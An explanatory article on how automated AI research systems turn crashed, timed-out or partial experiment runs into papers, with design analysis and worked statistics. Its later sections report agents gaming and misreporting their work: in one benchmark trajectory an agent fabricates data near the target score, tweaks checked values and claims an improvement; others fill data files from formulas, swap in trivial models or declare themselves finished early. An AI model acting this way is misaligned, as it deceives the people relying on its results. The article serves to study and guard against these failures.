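# AI-written papers that report results from crashed, timed-out or partial runs

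## How experiment runs become papers, and what an unfinished run does to a result

Automated research systems use language models to carry a research project from idea to finished paper. The models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, run the code and write up the outcome, mostly in machine learning and other fields where experiments run entirely on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, and reports that one of three manuscripts it wrote scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Such papers are also getting cheap. *FARS* (Tang, Sun et al., 2026) reports that its system produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each.

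Computer experiments often fail to finish. A program runs out of memory, a cluster stops a job at its time limit, or the agent running the experiment (a language model that can issue commands and read their output) moves on after three of five planned repetitions. This happens to human researchers too, and it isn't misconduct in itself. It becomes a problem when the AI system writes the paper as though the experiment had finished. Someone who reads only the paper can rarely tell, because an average over three repetitions looks just like an average over five.

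### From idea to manuscript

Most systems follow roughly the same steps, though they may name them differently. Suppose one is testing a new way to train an image classifier.

The process starts with an idea, written up in about a page with a hypothesis, a proposed method and some notion of what would count as success. A planning step turns the idea into a list of experiments that specifies the new method, the baseline (the existing method it has to beat), the datasets and the number of repetitions. The plan matters because it is often the only record of how many results there should be.

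Next the agent writes code. One script trains and tests the classifier. Another, the launcher, starts that script once for every combination of settings. A run is one execution of the training script with fixed settings. Training is partly random, for instance in the network's starting values and the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds to learn how much the result varies by chance.

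During a run, the script prints its progress to a log, and at the end it writes a score to a result file. The log, the result file, the code and the configuration are the run's artifacts. The run status records whether the run completed, crashed, hit a time limit or was stopped by the agent. It is usually stored separately, in the operating system or the cluster's scheduler, and is easy to overlook because computing an average score doesn't require checking it.

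In the version of The AI Scientist that Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced, a separate step gathers the results of repeats under different seeds and plots their mean and standard deviation. A typical script for this job averages the results in every file whose name fits a pattern, such as "seed_1" or "seed_2". If only three of five expected files exist, it averages those three without warning, unless someone has added a check.

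The writing stage then turns the results into a paper, filling in a conference template section by section from the tables, the plots and whatever notes the earlier steps kept. The plan gives the intended number of seeds and the scheduler records the status of each run, but the results table holds only one figure with a ± after it. A model that works from the table and the plan, without the run status, can easily write "averaged over five seeds" with no intention to deceive, because five is the number in the plan. Systems differ a good deal in how much of the run status they pass to the writing stage.

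### Four ways to fall short

An unfinished run is one that stopped before its planned end, or a set of runs that is missing some planned seeds or conditions. Runs can be unfinished in four ways, which leave different traces on disk.

| What happened | Exit status | Log | Result file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Nearly always nonzero | Breaks off, often at an error message | None, half of one, or an old one |
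| Time limit | Often 124 or 137, sometimes 1 or even 0 | Breaks off, often with no error message | None, an old one, or a score from mid-training |
| Early stop by the agent | Often 0; none if no script ever started | Short but orderly, or none | A tidy file based on too little work, or none |
| Missing seeds or conditions | None for the missing runs | None for the missing runs | None for the missing runs, good ones for the rest |

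The exit status is a number that a program returns to whatever started it, with zero meaning success and anything else meaning failure. A nonzero status shows that a run went wrong, but not always why. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of office agents in a simulated workplace, includes a task in which a colleague asks which jobs in an experiment review failed, and why. The five jobs had returned 0, 137, 0, 1 and 0. The job that returned 137 had run out of memory, and the job that returned 1 had hit a 450-second deadline. A Python script also returns 1 after any ordinary unhandled error, so someone who saw only the codes could easily have mistaken the timeout for a bug. The agent identified both causes correctly by looking up the failed jobs in the cluster's records.

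Time limits make exit statuses harder to interpret because the tools that enforce them follow different conventions. GNU's *timeout*, a common Linux command for running a program under a time limit, returns 124 when the time runs out and 137 when the run ends with a forced kill. So 137 can mean a memory failure on one machine and a deadline on another. The command also has an option to return the program's own exit status in place of 124. If that option is on and a training script catches the request to stop, saves its latest score and exits normally, the unfinished run leaves an exit status of 0 and a result file that looks normal.

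Limits of this sort are routine. Yamada and colleagues gave each experiment two hours in one version of The AI Scientist and one hour in another. Agents also work under budgets, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 19.3% of agent attempts in its tests ran out of budget before they produced a score. Those were whole attempts at a task rather than single experiment scripts, but an agent that runs out of budget halfway also leaves its experiments unfinished. Such interruptions are frequent in a long pipeline. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), in which agents reanalysed published finance papers under a grid of alternative choices, lists 91 cases in which the researchers had to restart a halted stage. Crashes, expired sessions and exhausted usage allowances accounted for 59 of these.

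An agent can stop early even when the machine has not failed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an extreme case in which a model ended its attempt after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and left an empty result and no experiment code. A milder form is harder to spot because the agent runs something, though much less than it planned, and leaves exit status 0 and a well-formed file with a real number in it. In its list of failures, *FIRE-Bench* (2026) separates agents that finish the scripts but never run them from agents that run the experiment on very few samples.

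Agents that stop early also can't be relied on to report it. The best figures come from a different field. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete attempts, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from attempts that had not reached every required outcome. These figures don't show whether research agents behave the same way, but they give little reason to trust a closing summary.

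When a result is missing seeds or conditions, every run that started may have finished, and the missing runs leave no error because they never began. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to write follow-up papers to 15 scientific articles, describes one case in detail. The agent planned to evaluate four families of kernels (the functions at the heart of its method) at two settings each, but its launcher included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. Checking against the launcher can catch a crashed run, but catching a run that was never launched requires checking against the plan. Human-designed checks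 can fail too. The finance study had to discard two stages because its own gate had passed an incomplete grid.

A crash, a time limit or an early stop can also leave a stale file. Programmers met this problem long before language models. The tool make rebuilds a program by rerunning only the steps whose output files are out of date, based on their time stamps. GNU's *Errors in Recipes* explains that when a step fails after it has begun to change its output file, the file is usually corrupt or incomplete, yet its time stamp marks it as current, so the next attempt doesn't rebuild it. The tool can delete such files, but not always. GNU's *Interrupting or Killing make* warns that if the system kills a program outright, the result can be "an up-to-date but corrupt target file", and recommends writing to a temporary file and renaming it only at the end.

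A complete results file from an earlier attempt is more dangerous than a half-written one, which the averaging script will often fail to read. If an agent tests its script on a tenth of the data, the test might save a score for seed 4. If the real run then crashes before it writes anything, the averaging script will read the old score, which is still there under the right name. The paper then contains a misattributed number, meaning one that exists in the artifacts but belongs to a different run from the one the paper names. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) is about this kind of error. One defence is to give every seed its own directory and to store the start time, end time and exit status with the configuration, as *Actions with Receipts* (2026) does for its evaluations of tool-using agents.

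### Unfinished, invented or wrong

Consider a line in a results table: 72.0 ± 1.0, five seeds. There are several quite different ways for this line to be false.

A paper that claims results from five seeds can be wrong in several ways. If three seeds finished and two crashed, the three scores are real but the reported number of runs is false. If no seed ran and the agent typed in a plausible figure, the paper contains a fabricated result, which is a reported result that no run produced. A related problem is placeholder data, made-up or simulated values that an agent puts where measured results should be, often to test the plotting code, and then forgets or declines to replace. Even if all five seeds finished, the result is worthless if a bug made the script measure accuracy on the training data.

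Honestly stating that three of five seeds finished is ordinary reporting of an unfinished run. A paper that does this may be weak, but it is not misleading on this point.

These problems need different checks. A list of run statuses will show the two crashed seeds, and it will expose a figure that didn't come from any run if somebody tries to match the figure to one. It won't reveal the bug, since every run on the list completed. It can also miss placeholder data if a script generated the values and exited normally, so somebody has to read the code to find it.

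Some studies use categories that distinguish unfinished, invented and wrong results. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, has three labels that match these fairly well: analysing fewer samples or conditions than the task required, producing synthetic or placeholder output, and using the right method with the wrong settings. Lee and colleagues instead have categories for false claims of completed work, reported numbers that contradict the evidence, mismatches between paper and code, and hard-coded results. These categories overlap by design, and a paper that passes off three seeds as five could fall into any of the first three. The closest match to unfinished runs, false claims of completed work, can also include work that nobody began. Treating a count in any of these categories as a count of unfinished runs would therefore overstate the problem by an unknown amount.

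Real cases can also combine unfinished runs with fabrication. An agent with three scores and two crashed runs might fill the two gaps with invented scores, 72.4 and 71.6, so that its table looks complete. It is fair to call those two scores fabricated and the other three real.

*Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a protocol for judging the work of machine-learning agents on physics data, distinguishes unfinished runs from bad results by checking separately whether training took place and whether the evaluation completed. In the cases it describes, the surviving records show one and three completed epochs (passes through the training data) and then stop, with no final score. The protocol marks the missing checks as unknown and forbids counting them as failures. By contrast, if a model collapses in training and its evaluation returns a non-finite value, the protocol counts the evaluation as completed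 and the collapse as its outcome. An agent that labels such a run "crashed" and omits it discards evidence against its own method.

### Five seeds, two crashes

How much harm can a couple of missing seeds do? The following example is invented, with round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a system plans to test a new method with five seeds. Three runs finish, with scores of 71, 72 and 73, and two crash. The crashed runs would have scored 58 and 60, but nobody in the example knows this. For simplicity, we treat the baseline's score as exactly 70, with no error.

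The three seeds that finished average 72.0, so the method seems to beat the baseline by 2.0 points. All five seeds would have averaged (71 + 72 + 73 + 58 + 60) / 5 = 66.8, which is 3.2 points below the baseline. The three scores are correct, but leaving out the other two reverses the result.

A careful author would put an interval around the average. With few repetitions the usual choice is the t-interval, which *Confidence Intervals and Bounds When σ is Unknown*, a set of course notes, derives as

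mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of scores and s is their standard deviation, which measures how far single scores tend to lie from the mean. Dividing s by √n gives the typical error of the mean, which shrinks as n grows. The multiplier t allows for s being only an estimate, and a poor one when there are just three scores. NIST, the US standards institute, defines t so that the range from −t to +t covers a chosen share of the t-distribution, here 95%. The value of t depends on the degrees of freedom, which are n − 1 for a single mean. The table from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, gives 4.30 for two degrees of freedom (three scores) and 2.78 for four (five scores). If the scores are independent draws from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, intervals built this way will contain the true mean in 95% of experiments.

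For the three surviving seeds, the deviations from the mean are −1, 0 and 1, so s = √(2/2) = 1. The interval is 72 ± 4.30 × 1 / √3, or 72 ± 2.5, which runs from 69.5 to 74.5. This includes 70, so an author who reports the interval and the three seeds has to acknowledge that there may be no gain.

If the paper instead reports the same numbers as coming from five seeds, the mean is still 72 and s is still 1, but n is now 5 and t drops to 2.78. The interval becomes 72 ± 2.78 × 1 / √5, or 70.8 to 73.2. This excludes 70, so the paper can claim a statistically significant improvement. Changing one digit has halved the width of the interval. The smaller t accounts for more of the change than the larger n under the root does, which is typical of very small samples, where each extra seed makes the result look much more certain.

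Correct labelling does not solve the problem. The interval correctly computed from three seeds is wide enough to include the baseline, but it does not include 66.8, the average that the full set of seeds would have given. The formula assumes that the three scores are a fair sample of the method's performance, which they are not, and changing n does not correct for that.

The complete experiment would have established rather little. The five scores have a standard deviation of about 7.2, and the confidence interval for their mean runs from 57.9 to 75.7, so the full data would not have proved the method worse than the baseline. They would have shown that it scores in the low seventies on some seeds and around sixty on others. Anyone thinking of using the method would want to know this, and the finished runs alone give no sign of it.

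Someone who has only the scores from the completed seeds can still calculate how low the missing scores would have to be to erase the gain. For the five-seed average to equal 70, the total must be 350. The three completed seeds total 216, so the two missing scores would have to total 134, an average of 67. That is four points below the lowest completed score. Whether this is reassuring depends on why the two seeds crashed.

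### When crashes depend on the outcome

Suppose first that the crashes had nothing to do with the scores, as when a power cut hits two machines. Two of the five seeds can be lost in ten equally likely ways, and the average of the remaining three ranges from 63.0 to 72.0. The mean of those ten averages is 66.8, exactly the average of all five seeds. Random losses therefore make a result noisier but do not push it in a particular direction. The remaining seeds average above the baseline in only one of the ten cases, when the two worst seeds crash.

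If bad seeds are more likely to crash, that one case stops being a fluke. The general relation is short. Let Y be the score that a seed would get if it finished, and let S be 1 if the run survives and 0 if it does not. Then

average of survivors − average of all = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The covariance Cov(Y, S) is positive when higher-scoring seeds survive more often, and P(S = 1) is the share of runs that survive. In the example, the bias is 3.12 / 0.6 = 5.2, the gap between 72.0 and 66.8. When survival is unrelated to the score, the covariance and the bias are both zero. For a given covariance, the bias grows as fewer runs survive.

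There are good reasons to expect a positive covariance in machine learning. Training can diverge, meaning that the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) grows until it is no longer a finite number, and many scripts then stop with an error. The seeds that diverge are plausibly the ones on which the method was already unstable and would have scored badly if the script had continued. A time limit can have the same effect if it cuts off seeds that converge slowly. An agent can cause the covariance most directly, by watching scores come in and stopping the unpromising runs. It is then choosing its sample by the outcome, even if it only means to save computing time. Other failures, such as a full disk or a lost network connection, are harmless in this respect. An error message may help to tell the two kinds of failure apart, but a count of crashes will not.

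The bias also may not cancel out when a new method is compared with its baseline. Baseline code is often old and well used, while the agent may have written the new method's code an hour earlier. The new method will probably lose more seeds to unfinished runs, so this selection would inflate its results more than the baseline's.

Replacing each crashed seed with a new one until five have finished does not help either, because the sample then excludes the seeds on which the method breaks. This is a problem even though the paper could truthfully report five completed seeds and n = 5 would be the right number for the formula. The remedy for a crash with an external cause is to rerun the same seed, while a crash caused by the method belongs in the results.

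Evaluators of AI agents have written rules for failed runs, because their test runs fail too. When the test setup decided an attempt's outcome, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) replaces the attempt with a rerun of the same task and configuration. It keeps an attempt in which the agent never sends an email the task depends on, because that outcome is the agent's own. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains agents to predict failure, leaves infrastructure failures out of its labels but calculates solve rates over the full sets of 500 and 266 tasks. A fixed denominator works well for solve rates, because an attempt without a result can count as unsolved, but it doesn't work for average accuracy. Entering the two crashed seeds as zeros would give 43.2, which is even further from 66.8 than the average of the seeds that finished. A paper reporting this kind of score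 needs to state how many seeds it planned, how many finished, and what happened to the rest.

### Training runs that stop halfway

The seeds discussed so far either finished or gave no score. A run that hits its time limit often leaves a real score from partway through training, which is tempting to report. Whether that score overstates the method's performance depends on the method's learning curve.

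Two more invented methods both start at a score of 32. Method A levels off at 72, while method B learns half as fast but levels off at 76. After e epochs, A's score is 72 − 40 × exp(−e/10) and B's is 76 − 44 × exp(−e/20). A leads by 66.6 to 59.8 after 20 epochs, but the curves cross at about epoch 46, and B leads by 75.7 to 72.0 after 100. Anyone who stops both runs before epoch 46 will report the wrong winner.

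Real training shows the same reversals. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, the rules by which a network updates its weights, on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Many improved quickly at first and then flattened out. Early curves tended to exaggerate the differences between optimizers, and the ranking sometimes reversed before training ended. Changing just one setting, weight decay, could make a model improve faster at first but plateau later. They recommend comparing optimizers only at the final checkpoint, the model saved at the end of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also calls for results at several training lengths, including the actual endpoint, because rankings can flip late.

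Part of the reason is the learning rate, the size of each update. Training schedules usually shrink it towards the end, and the curves can cross while it shrinks. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, trains on 3.2 billion tokens (fragments of text) and notes that its score at 0.4 billion is not what a run planned to end there would have produced, because the shorter run would have finished shrinking its learning rate by then. A run that stopped at 40% is therefore not equivalent to a smaller experiment that finished. *ZEMA* also points out that two runs interrupted at the same point on the same schedule can still be compared with each other, but the comparison holds only at that point.

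An unfinished run can make a method look better or worse than it is. If a time limit stops both methods early, the comparison favours the one that improves faster early in training. If it stops only the new method and the baseline finishes, the new method will usually look worse than it is. When the limit is set in hours, a method that needs more computation per epoch will also complete fewer epochs.

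Early scores are often informative, and researchers routinely use them to decide which settings deserve a full run. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested how well this works for direct preference optimisation, a way of tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers. At about 20% of a full run, the leading configuration was already the eventual winner for the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but not for the model with 1 billion. For that model, the early reading was taken at step 400, but the eventual winner first took the lead at step 1,400, and the lead changed again at the last checkpoint before the end. A partial run is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding what to run next, but reporting its scores as final results is risky, and readers who don't know that the run was partial can't judge that risk.

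## What pipelines tell the writing stage about failed runs

The model that writes a paper can mention a partial run only if the pipeline passes that information to it. The developers of three systems have published enough detail to check whether this happens: the first AI Scientist from 2024, its successor AI Scientist-v2, and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system whose agents play the members of a small university research group. The language models in these systems are now out of date, but much of the handling of failed runs is ordinary program code, and a better model doesn't change what that code passes along.

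### The first AI Scientist

In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the system starts from a small working experiment, such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. Aider, a coding assistant built on a language model, plans a list of experiments, edits the script for each one and runs them in order. If a run fails or takes too long, the system sends the error back to Aider, which changes the code and tries again, up to four times. According to a 2026 account of this design by Yamada and colleagues, the system runs at most five experiments, each subject to the two-hour limit mentioned earlier.

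After each completed experiment, Aider receives the results and writes an entry in an experimental journal. After the last experiment, it edits a plotting script and adds a note on what each plot contains. The notes and plots then go to the writing stage, which fills in the conference template. Lu and colleagues consider the notes and plots sufficient for the write-up. They also instruct the writer to use only real results, taken from the notes and code-generated figures.

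That instruction is aimed at invented numbers. It does little about an experiment that finished in a reduced form, because the number in the notes is real. The retry loop makes reduced experiments likely, since the easiest way to fix a run that exceeds two hours is to use fewer epochs, less data or fewer seeds. The smaller run finishes normally, and the system moves on to the next experiment. Information about the cut can then reach the writing stage only through the journal, if Aider recorded it there. Yamada and colleagues list metrics, plots and observations as the journal's contents, and don't mention failed attempts or departures from the plan.

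The notes on the figures are also a weak point, because Aider worked from text alone in the 2024 version and never saw the plots it described. It could only describe what the plotting script was supposed to draw. If a run stopped at epoch 40 of 100, Aider might still present the cut-off training curve as a complete one.

Neither account of the experiment phase specifies what happens when the fourth repair also fails. The system might drop the idea and write no paper, or it might skip that experiment and write up the others. In the second case the paper would lack a planned condition, and readers would again depend on Aider's notes to learn that it was missing.

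The last stage is a paper-only review, in which an automated reviewer reads the text of the finished PDF without access to the artifacts. The reviewer can object that three seeds are too few, but it can't discover that a paper reporting five seeds used only three.

### AI Scientist-v2 and its search tree

AI Scientist-v2, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list of experiments with a search tree. Each node is one attempt at an experiment. They report that the system records each attempt's plan, script, any error trace, run time, metrics, figures, comments from other models and final status. The record includes most of what a careful author would want to know about a single run.

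Each node's final status is either buggy or non-buggy. If the script raises an error, the system stores the message and marks the node as buggy. If the script finishes, the system plots the results and shows the plots to a vision-language model. If the model finds a problem, such as a missing legend, the system also marks the node as buggy. In each later round, the system picks several nodes to continue from. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it, and otherwise it refines a promising non-buggy one. The developers describe no fixed number of retries.

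The label "buggy" covers both a crash in the third epoch and a completed experiment with an unclear axis. The label "non-buggy" is more misleading, because it means only that the script ended without an error and the plots looked acceptable, not that the script did everything in the plan. A script that ran out of memory on one dataset, caught the error and went on to the next would still be labelled non-buggy. The 2026 account describes the buggy label only for errors and faulty plots. A script that hits the one-hour limit probably counts as an error, but the account doesn't specify this.

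The search goes through four stages, and only the first two have to pass a completion check before they end. The first ends when a basic prototype runs. The second, which tunes the settings, ends when the training curves have converged and the code has run successfully on at least two datasets. The third and fourth stages produce the main results and the ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed), and they end when the computing budget runs out, whether or not the planned experiments have been run.

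The third stage also checks run time, but in the opposite direction. If runs finish much faster than their allotted time, the system suggests making the experiments more complex. This uses the budget sensibly, but it pushes runs closer to the time limit.

The one manuscript that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold tested much less than its proposal had planned. It added a penalty during training to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The proposal included tests on two existing datasets, SCAN and COGS, applications to machine translation and semantic parsing, and a comparison with other techniques. The finished paper tested the idea on synthetic arithmetic expressions, and both the reviewers and the developers asked for broader experiments. Nothing in the developers' assessment suggests that the paper claimed the missing tests, so the writing stage does not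 seem to have simply copied the plan. This is only one paper, which the developers had picked from several, but it shows that the pipeline can produce a finished manuscript when much of the proposed work is missing.

### When some of the repeats fail

At the end of each stage, v2 reruns its best experiment under different seeds, in what the developers call replication nodes. An aggregation node then averages these repeats without running a new experiment. A model writes the node's script, which reads the earlier results.

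Suppose the five seeds in the earlier example are five replication nodes, and two of them crash. The system marks those two as buggy. Yamada and colleagues describe extra debugging nodes for errors in tuning and in ablations, but not for failed replications. Their 2025 and 2026 accounts also give no rule for averaging an incomplete set. The outcome therefore depends on a script that a model writes anew for each project. A good script would stop or print the number of seeds next to the average, but one without either safeguard would average the three files it finds and report 72.0.

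If a model repairs the two crashed nodes by lowering the learning rate for only those seeds, the five scores come from two versions of the method, and their average doesn't describe either version. The system would have to rerun all five seeds with the repaired code or report that two of them crashed.

To write the paper, v2 first combines results from several stages into compound figures. Given a target page length, a reasoning model then writes the whole manuscript in a single pass and revises it. During the revision, a vision-language model checks each figure together with its caption and the passages that refer to it. This check, which the first AI Scientist lacked, can catch a caption that describes the wrong curve, but it works from screenshots and can't detect a missing seed. It also misses errors it is meant to find. In the accepted manuscript, the developers found a caption that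 described the validation loss incorrectly and a figure that contradicted the text.

The only direct check for errors in the code was manual. When Yamada and colleagues chose the three manuscripts to submit, one criterion was that the code had implemented the idea correctly and run without errors. They note that the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, without this filtering. Anyone else who runs the system would have to do the filtering themselves.

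### Agent Laboratory

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-phase workflow of literature review, experimentation and report writing. Its mle-solver tool produces the experiments, and its paper-solver tool produces the paper. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) adds that language models score both the code and the paper to guide their development. The details of this scoring, which matter as much as the rules for retries, are in *Agent Laboratory*'s published code.

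The mle-solver prompts a model to write one program that runs every experiment in the plan. It runs the program and searches the output for the phrase "CODE EXECUTION ERROR". If the phrase appears, a repair model receives the code and the error, and the solver runs the repaired version. A setting limits each proposed program to two runs, one as written and one repaired. If both fail, the solver discards the program and requests another. This can repeat without limit until a first program runs without producing the error phrase and receives a score. The system can't reach the writing stage before then, so a project in which nothing ever ran does not become a paper.

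Data preparation has time limits of 60 and 120 seconds, while experiments use the default limit of the function that executes code. The prompt contains a recommendation to write a smaller program to avoid running out of time and an instruction to cover every point in the plan, but a model may not be able to do both.

The block works only for programs that fail as a whole. When all the experiments are in one program, the natural way to keep it running is to catch errors one experiment at a time. The repair model's instructions, which are to fix the reported error and remove "any other potential errors", also favor this approach. A repaired program might skip a crashed seed and print the average of the rest. The error phrase would then never appear, and the solver would treat the run as a success.

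The score could catch this, because a language model reads the plan, the code and the printed output, and rates from 0 to 1 how well the program followed the plan and produced the proper output. However, the solver uses the score only to rank programs, and there is no minimum. A program that scores 0.2 goes forward if no better one is found, and by default there are only two further rounds. An example configuration requires the agents to evaluate on all 500 questions of a mathematics test. If a program covered only 300, the scoring model might lower the score, but the code doesn't include a check on the number of questions that would stop the program from going forward. The plan can also be missing, because if the planning agents don't agree on one within their allotted steps, the default is to record "No plan specified." and continue.

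The writer receives the plan, the best-scoring program, its printed output, a literature review and an interpretation that two other agents have worked out in discussion. The printed output is an advantage over the first AI Scientist's notes because the writer can see any failure the program prints, such as a failed seed. The writer doesn't receive the output of discarded programs, so it can't tell whether the method worked on the first try or only after repeated crashes.

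The prompts limit the writer to results that have been run and saved in the logs, require it to match the numbers exactly, and allow comparisons and confidence intervals only if such results exist. But the agents that interpret the results are supposed to find an "exciting interpretation" that could make a compelling paper. The writer also has to produce about 4,000 words, and it gets repeated reminders of how many are missing until it reaches that length. A single experiment with three seeds doesn't easily fill that much space. These instructions don't require false statements, but they discourage the writer from reporting that two of three seeds crashed.

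The scoring of the paper is a more serious weakness. The paper-solver tries out edits and keeps the draft with the highest score, but the scoring model receives only the plan and the draft, not the program's output. It therefore can't detect the error in a draft that falsely reports all five planned seeds. If it penalises an honest draft for departing from the plan by reporting only three, the system will select the false draft even though the writer produced both. The review form also instructs the scoring model to reward authors for being open about limitations, which favours the honest draft, but the code doesn't show which effect is stronger. Three reviewer agents later read the same plan and draft, but under the default settings the project ends whatever they conclude.

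The figures in a paper can come from a different program than its numbers. The solver deletes old figure files before it handles each new program. The paper's numbers come from the best-scoring program, but the figures on disk come from the last program that saved any. The developers have disabled a line of code that would rerun the best program to regenerate its figures. If the last program saved its first figure and then crashed, that figure stays on disk, and the prompt for the methods section requires including any figure that exists under the expected name. A plot from a crashed run can therefore appear beside numbers from a completed one, and readers would reasonably assume that both came from the same experiment.

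With the AgentRxiv extension, finished papers also go to a shared server where other agents can search for and build on them. The search results contain a five-sentence summary written by a small model, and the summary could easily omit a detail like the number of completed seeds.

### Where the run status gets lost

The table follows a crashed or shortened run from the script to the paper. "Documented" means that a published description or the code contains the weak point, not that anyone has caught it producing a false claim. "Possible" means that the published design would allow information about the failure to be lost.

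| Step | How the status gets lost | Documented or possible |
|---|---|---|
| The script runs | It catches the error from a crashed seed and exits normally | Possible in all three; Agent Laboratory's repair prompt makes it more likely |
| The agent retries | It gets the run to finish by making the experiment smaller | Possible in all three |
| The pipeline records the outcome | It replaces the exit status with a cruder signal | Documented in v2 (one label for crashes and bad plots) and Agent Laboratory (a search for an error phrase) |
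| Files stay on disk | A later step uses output from a different run | Documented for figures in Agent Laboratory; possible for result files in the other two |
| A script averages the repeats | It uses the seeds it finds and ignores the rest | Possible in v2 |
| A model summarises the results | The notes leave out the error | Possible in the first AI Scientist; possible in Agent Laboratory too, but its writer also gets the printed output |
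| The pipeline hands over to the writer | The failed attempts and their errors stay behind | Documented in Agent Laboratory; possible in the other two |
| The writer describes the experiment | It takes the number of seeds from the plan | Possible in all three; Agent Laboratory documents that the writer and the scoring model both receive the plan |
| The writer completes the manuscript | It has a template or a length to fill, whatever the runs produced | Documented in all three |

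The checks in these systems mostly handle outright failure well. A script that stops with an error triggers a repair in all three, and Agent Laboratory doesn't start writing until something has run. Partial failure gets much less attention. None of the published descriptions includes a step that counts the planned and finished seeds and gives both numbers to the writing stage.

The early losses of information in the table also make the later ones harder to prevent. A writing model that is told two seeds crashed can still report it in a long paper with every section filled in, but without that information it has no reason to look for the crashes. In Agent Laboratory, printing one line per seed would be enough to pass the information on, but the model that writes the program determines whether it prints such a line.

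## Records of what agents did when a run failed

Trajectories are the best evidence of what an agent does when it sees a run fail and still has to deliver a result. They are logs of the commands the agent issued, the output that came back and the messages the agent wrote. The published designs of these pipelines show where the status of a run can get lost, but not how an agent responds to a failure it has seen.

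### An import that never finished

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) includes an unusually detailed record of this kind, with times. In each of the benchmark's 48 tasks, an agent receives a research paper with its code, dataset and published score, and has to beat that score. In the trajectory labeled Run 101, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had six hours to improve NeuralWalker, a network that predicts a property of molecules from their structure. The score to beat was a mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and true values) of 0.065.

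At 00:09 in the log, the agent started reading the repository and the paper, and it planned an improvement to the required model. At 00:26 a training command hit a five-minute time limit. The agent decided to raise the limit and speed up the training, but further attempts failed because of missing libraries and mismatched array shapes.

After about two hours of this, the agent gave up on NeuralWalker and wrote a simpler network. That script started at 03:37 and hit a 30-minute limit. The agent blamed a slow training loop and wrote an even smaller version, which also hit the limit. It tested the machine itself only after both scripts had timed out. A one-line program that printed a greeting worked, but one that imported PyTorch, the library that does the training, timed out with exit status 124. If the import was already hanging an hour earlier, neither of the simplified scripts ever reached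 its training loop.

At 04:40 the agent knew what was blocking it and had almost an hour and a half left. It could have tried to repair the installation or reported that it had no result. Instead it announced that it would write a solution without PyTorch that "still meets the requirements". The new script replaced the molecules with random inputs and generated random target values clustered around 0.065, which was the published error and has no meaning as a property of a molecule. Guessing 0.065 every time would give an error of about 0.016 on these targets, so a model could beat the published score without learning anything. The script also altered some of the values that the benchmark's automatic checks inspect, so that training would look normal.

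Less than a minute after announcing this plan, the agent had an error value of 0.0264 and reported a significant improvement on the baseline. It had evaluated neither the required model nor the required data. Moukpe and colleagues use a language model to grade complete logs, and it gave this run a failing grade.

A list of run statuses would show this attempt ending in success, because the script that produced the placeholder data ran to the end. The agent had every earlier timeout in its own log and claimed success anyway, so passing the run status along would not have been enough.

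Run 101 is one of two trajectories that Moukpe and colleagues describe in detail, out of 1,152 in the study. They also labeled 45 runs that their audit had flagged for specification gaming, a broad term for meeting a benchmark's criteria by illegitimate means. A run could have more than one label. The agent replaced the real dataset with random or generated data in 23 runs, swapped the required model for a trivial one in 15, and returned a fixed value in 12. One example of a fixed value is code that returns the published score whenever the evaluation raises an error, so a crash is reported as a result.

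Repeated technical failures, such as timeouts, memory errors and missing libraries, occurred in 89% of the gaming runs. Moukpe and colleagues warn against reading this as strong evidence that failures lead to gaming. They give no matching figure for runs that passed the audit, and that figure could also be high when tasks use untidy research code. How they chose the 45 runs is also unclear, since the rates elsewhere in the paper work out to about 140 flagged runs.

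Those rates vary widely. With the simpler of two agent programs, the audit flagged between 9.4% and 10.9% of GPT-5's runs and between 33.3% and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's, depending on the time allowed. With the other program, which searches through several candidate solutions, it flagged none. The study didn't isolate which difference between the programs explains the gap, and it didn't measure how often the audit is wrong. It is also impossible to tell from these figures how many flagged runs were unfinished, because an agent can replace a dataset even when nothing has crashed.

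### Data files filled from a formula

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in physics. Each of its 30 tasks is based on a published paper whose results depend on substantial computation. The agent gets the text of the paper and has to write the code from scratch, with 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit that ranges from about 13 minutes to six hours. It delivers the code, an analysis of the method, and data files with the numbers behind the paper's figures. The instructions prohibit hard-coded output.

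In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code that raised errors, failed to converge or ran too slowly. It then filled the data files with fixed values, or with numbers from a simplified formula or a hand-fitted curve, without tracking down the cause of the failure. The files met the format requirements, so the made-up data was hard to detect from the files alone.

One task called for the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating how chains of interacting quantum particles behave. The method builds up the chain in a warm-up phase, keeping only the most important states at each step, and then sweeps back and forth along the chain to refine the answer. The agent's code appeared to include both phases, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that wrote the figure data computed exponential decay curves from constants the agent had put into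 the code, without using the simulation. The numbers in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

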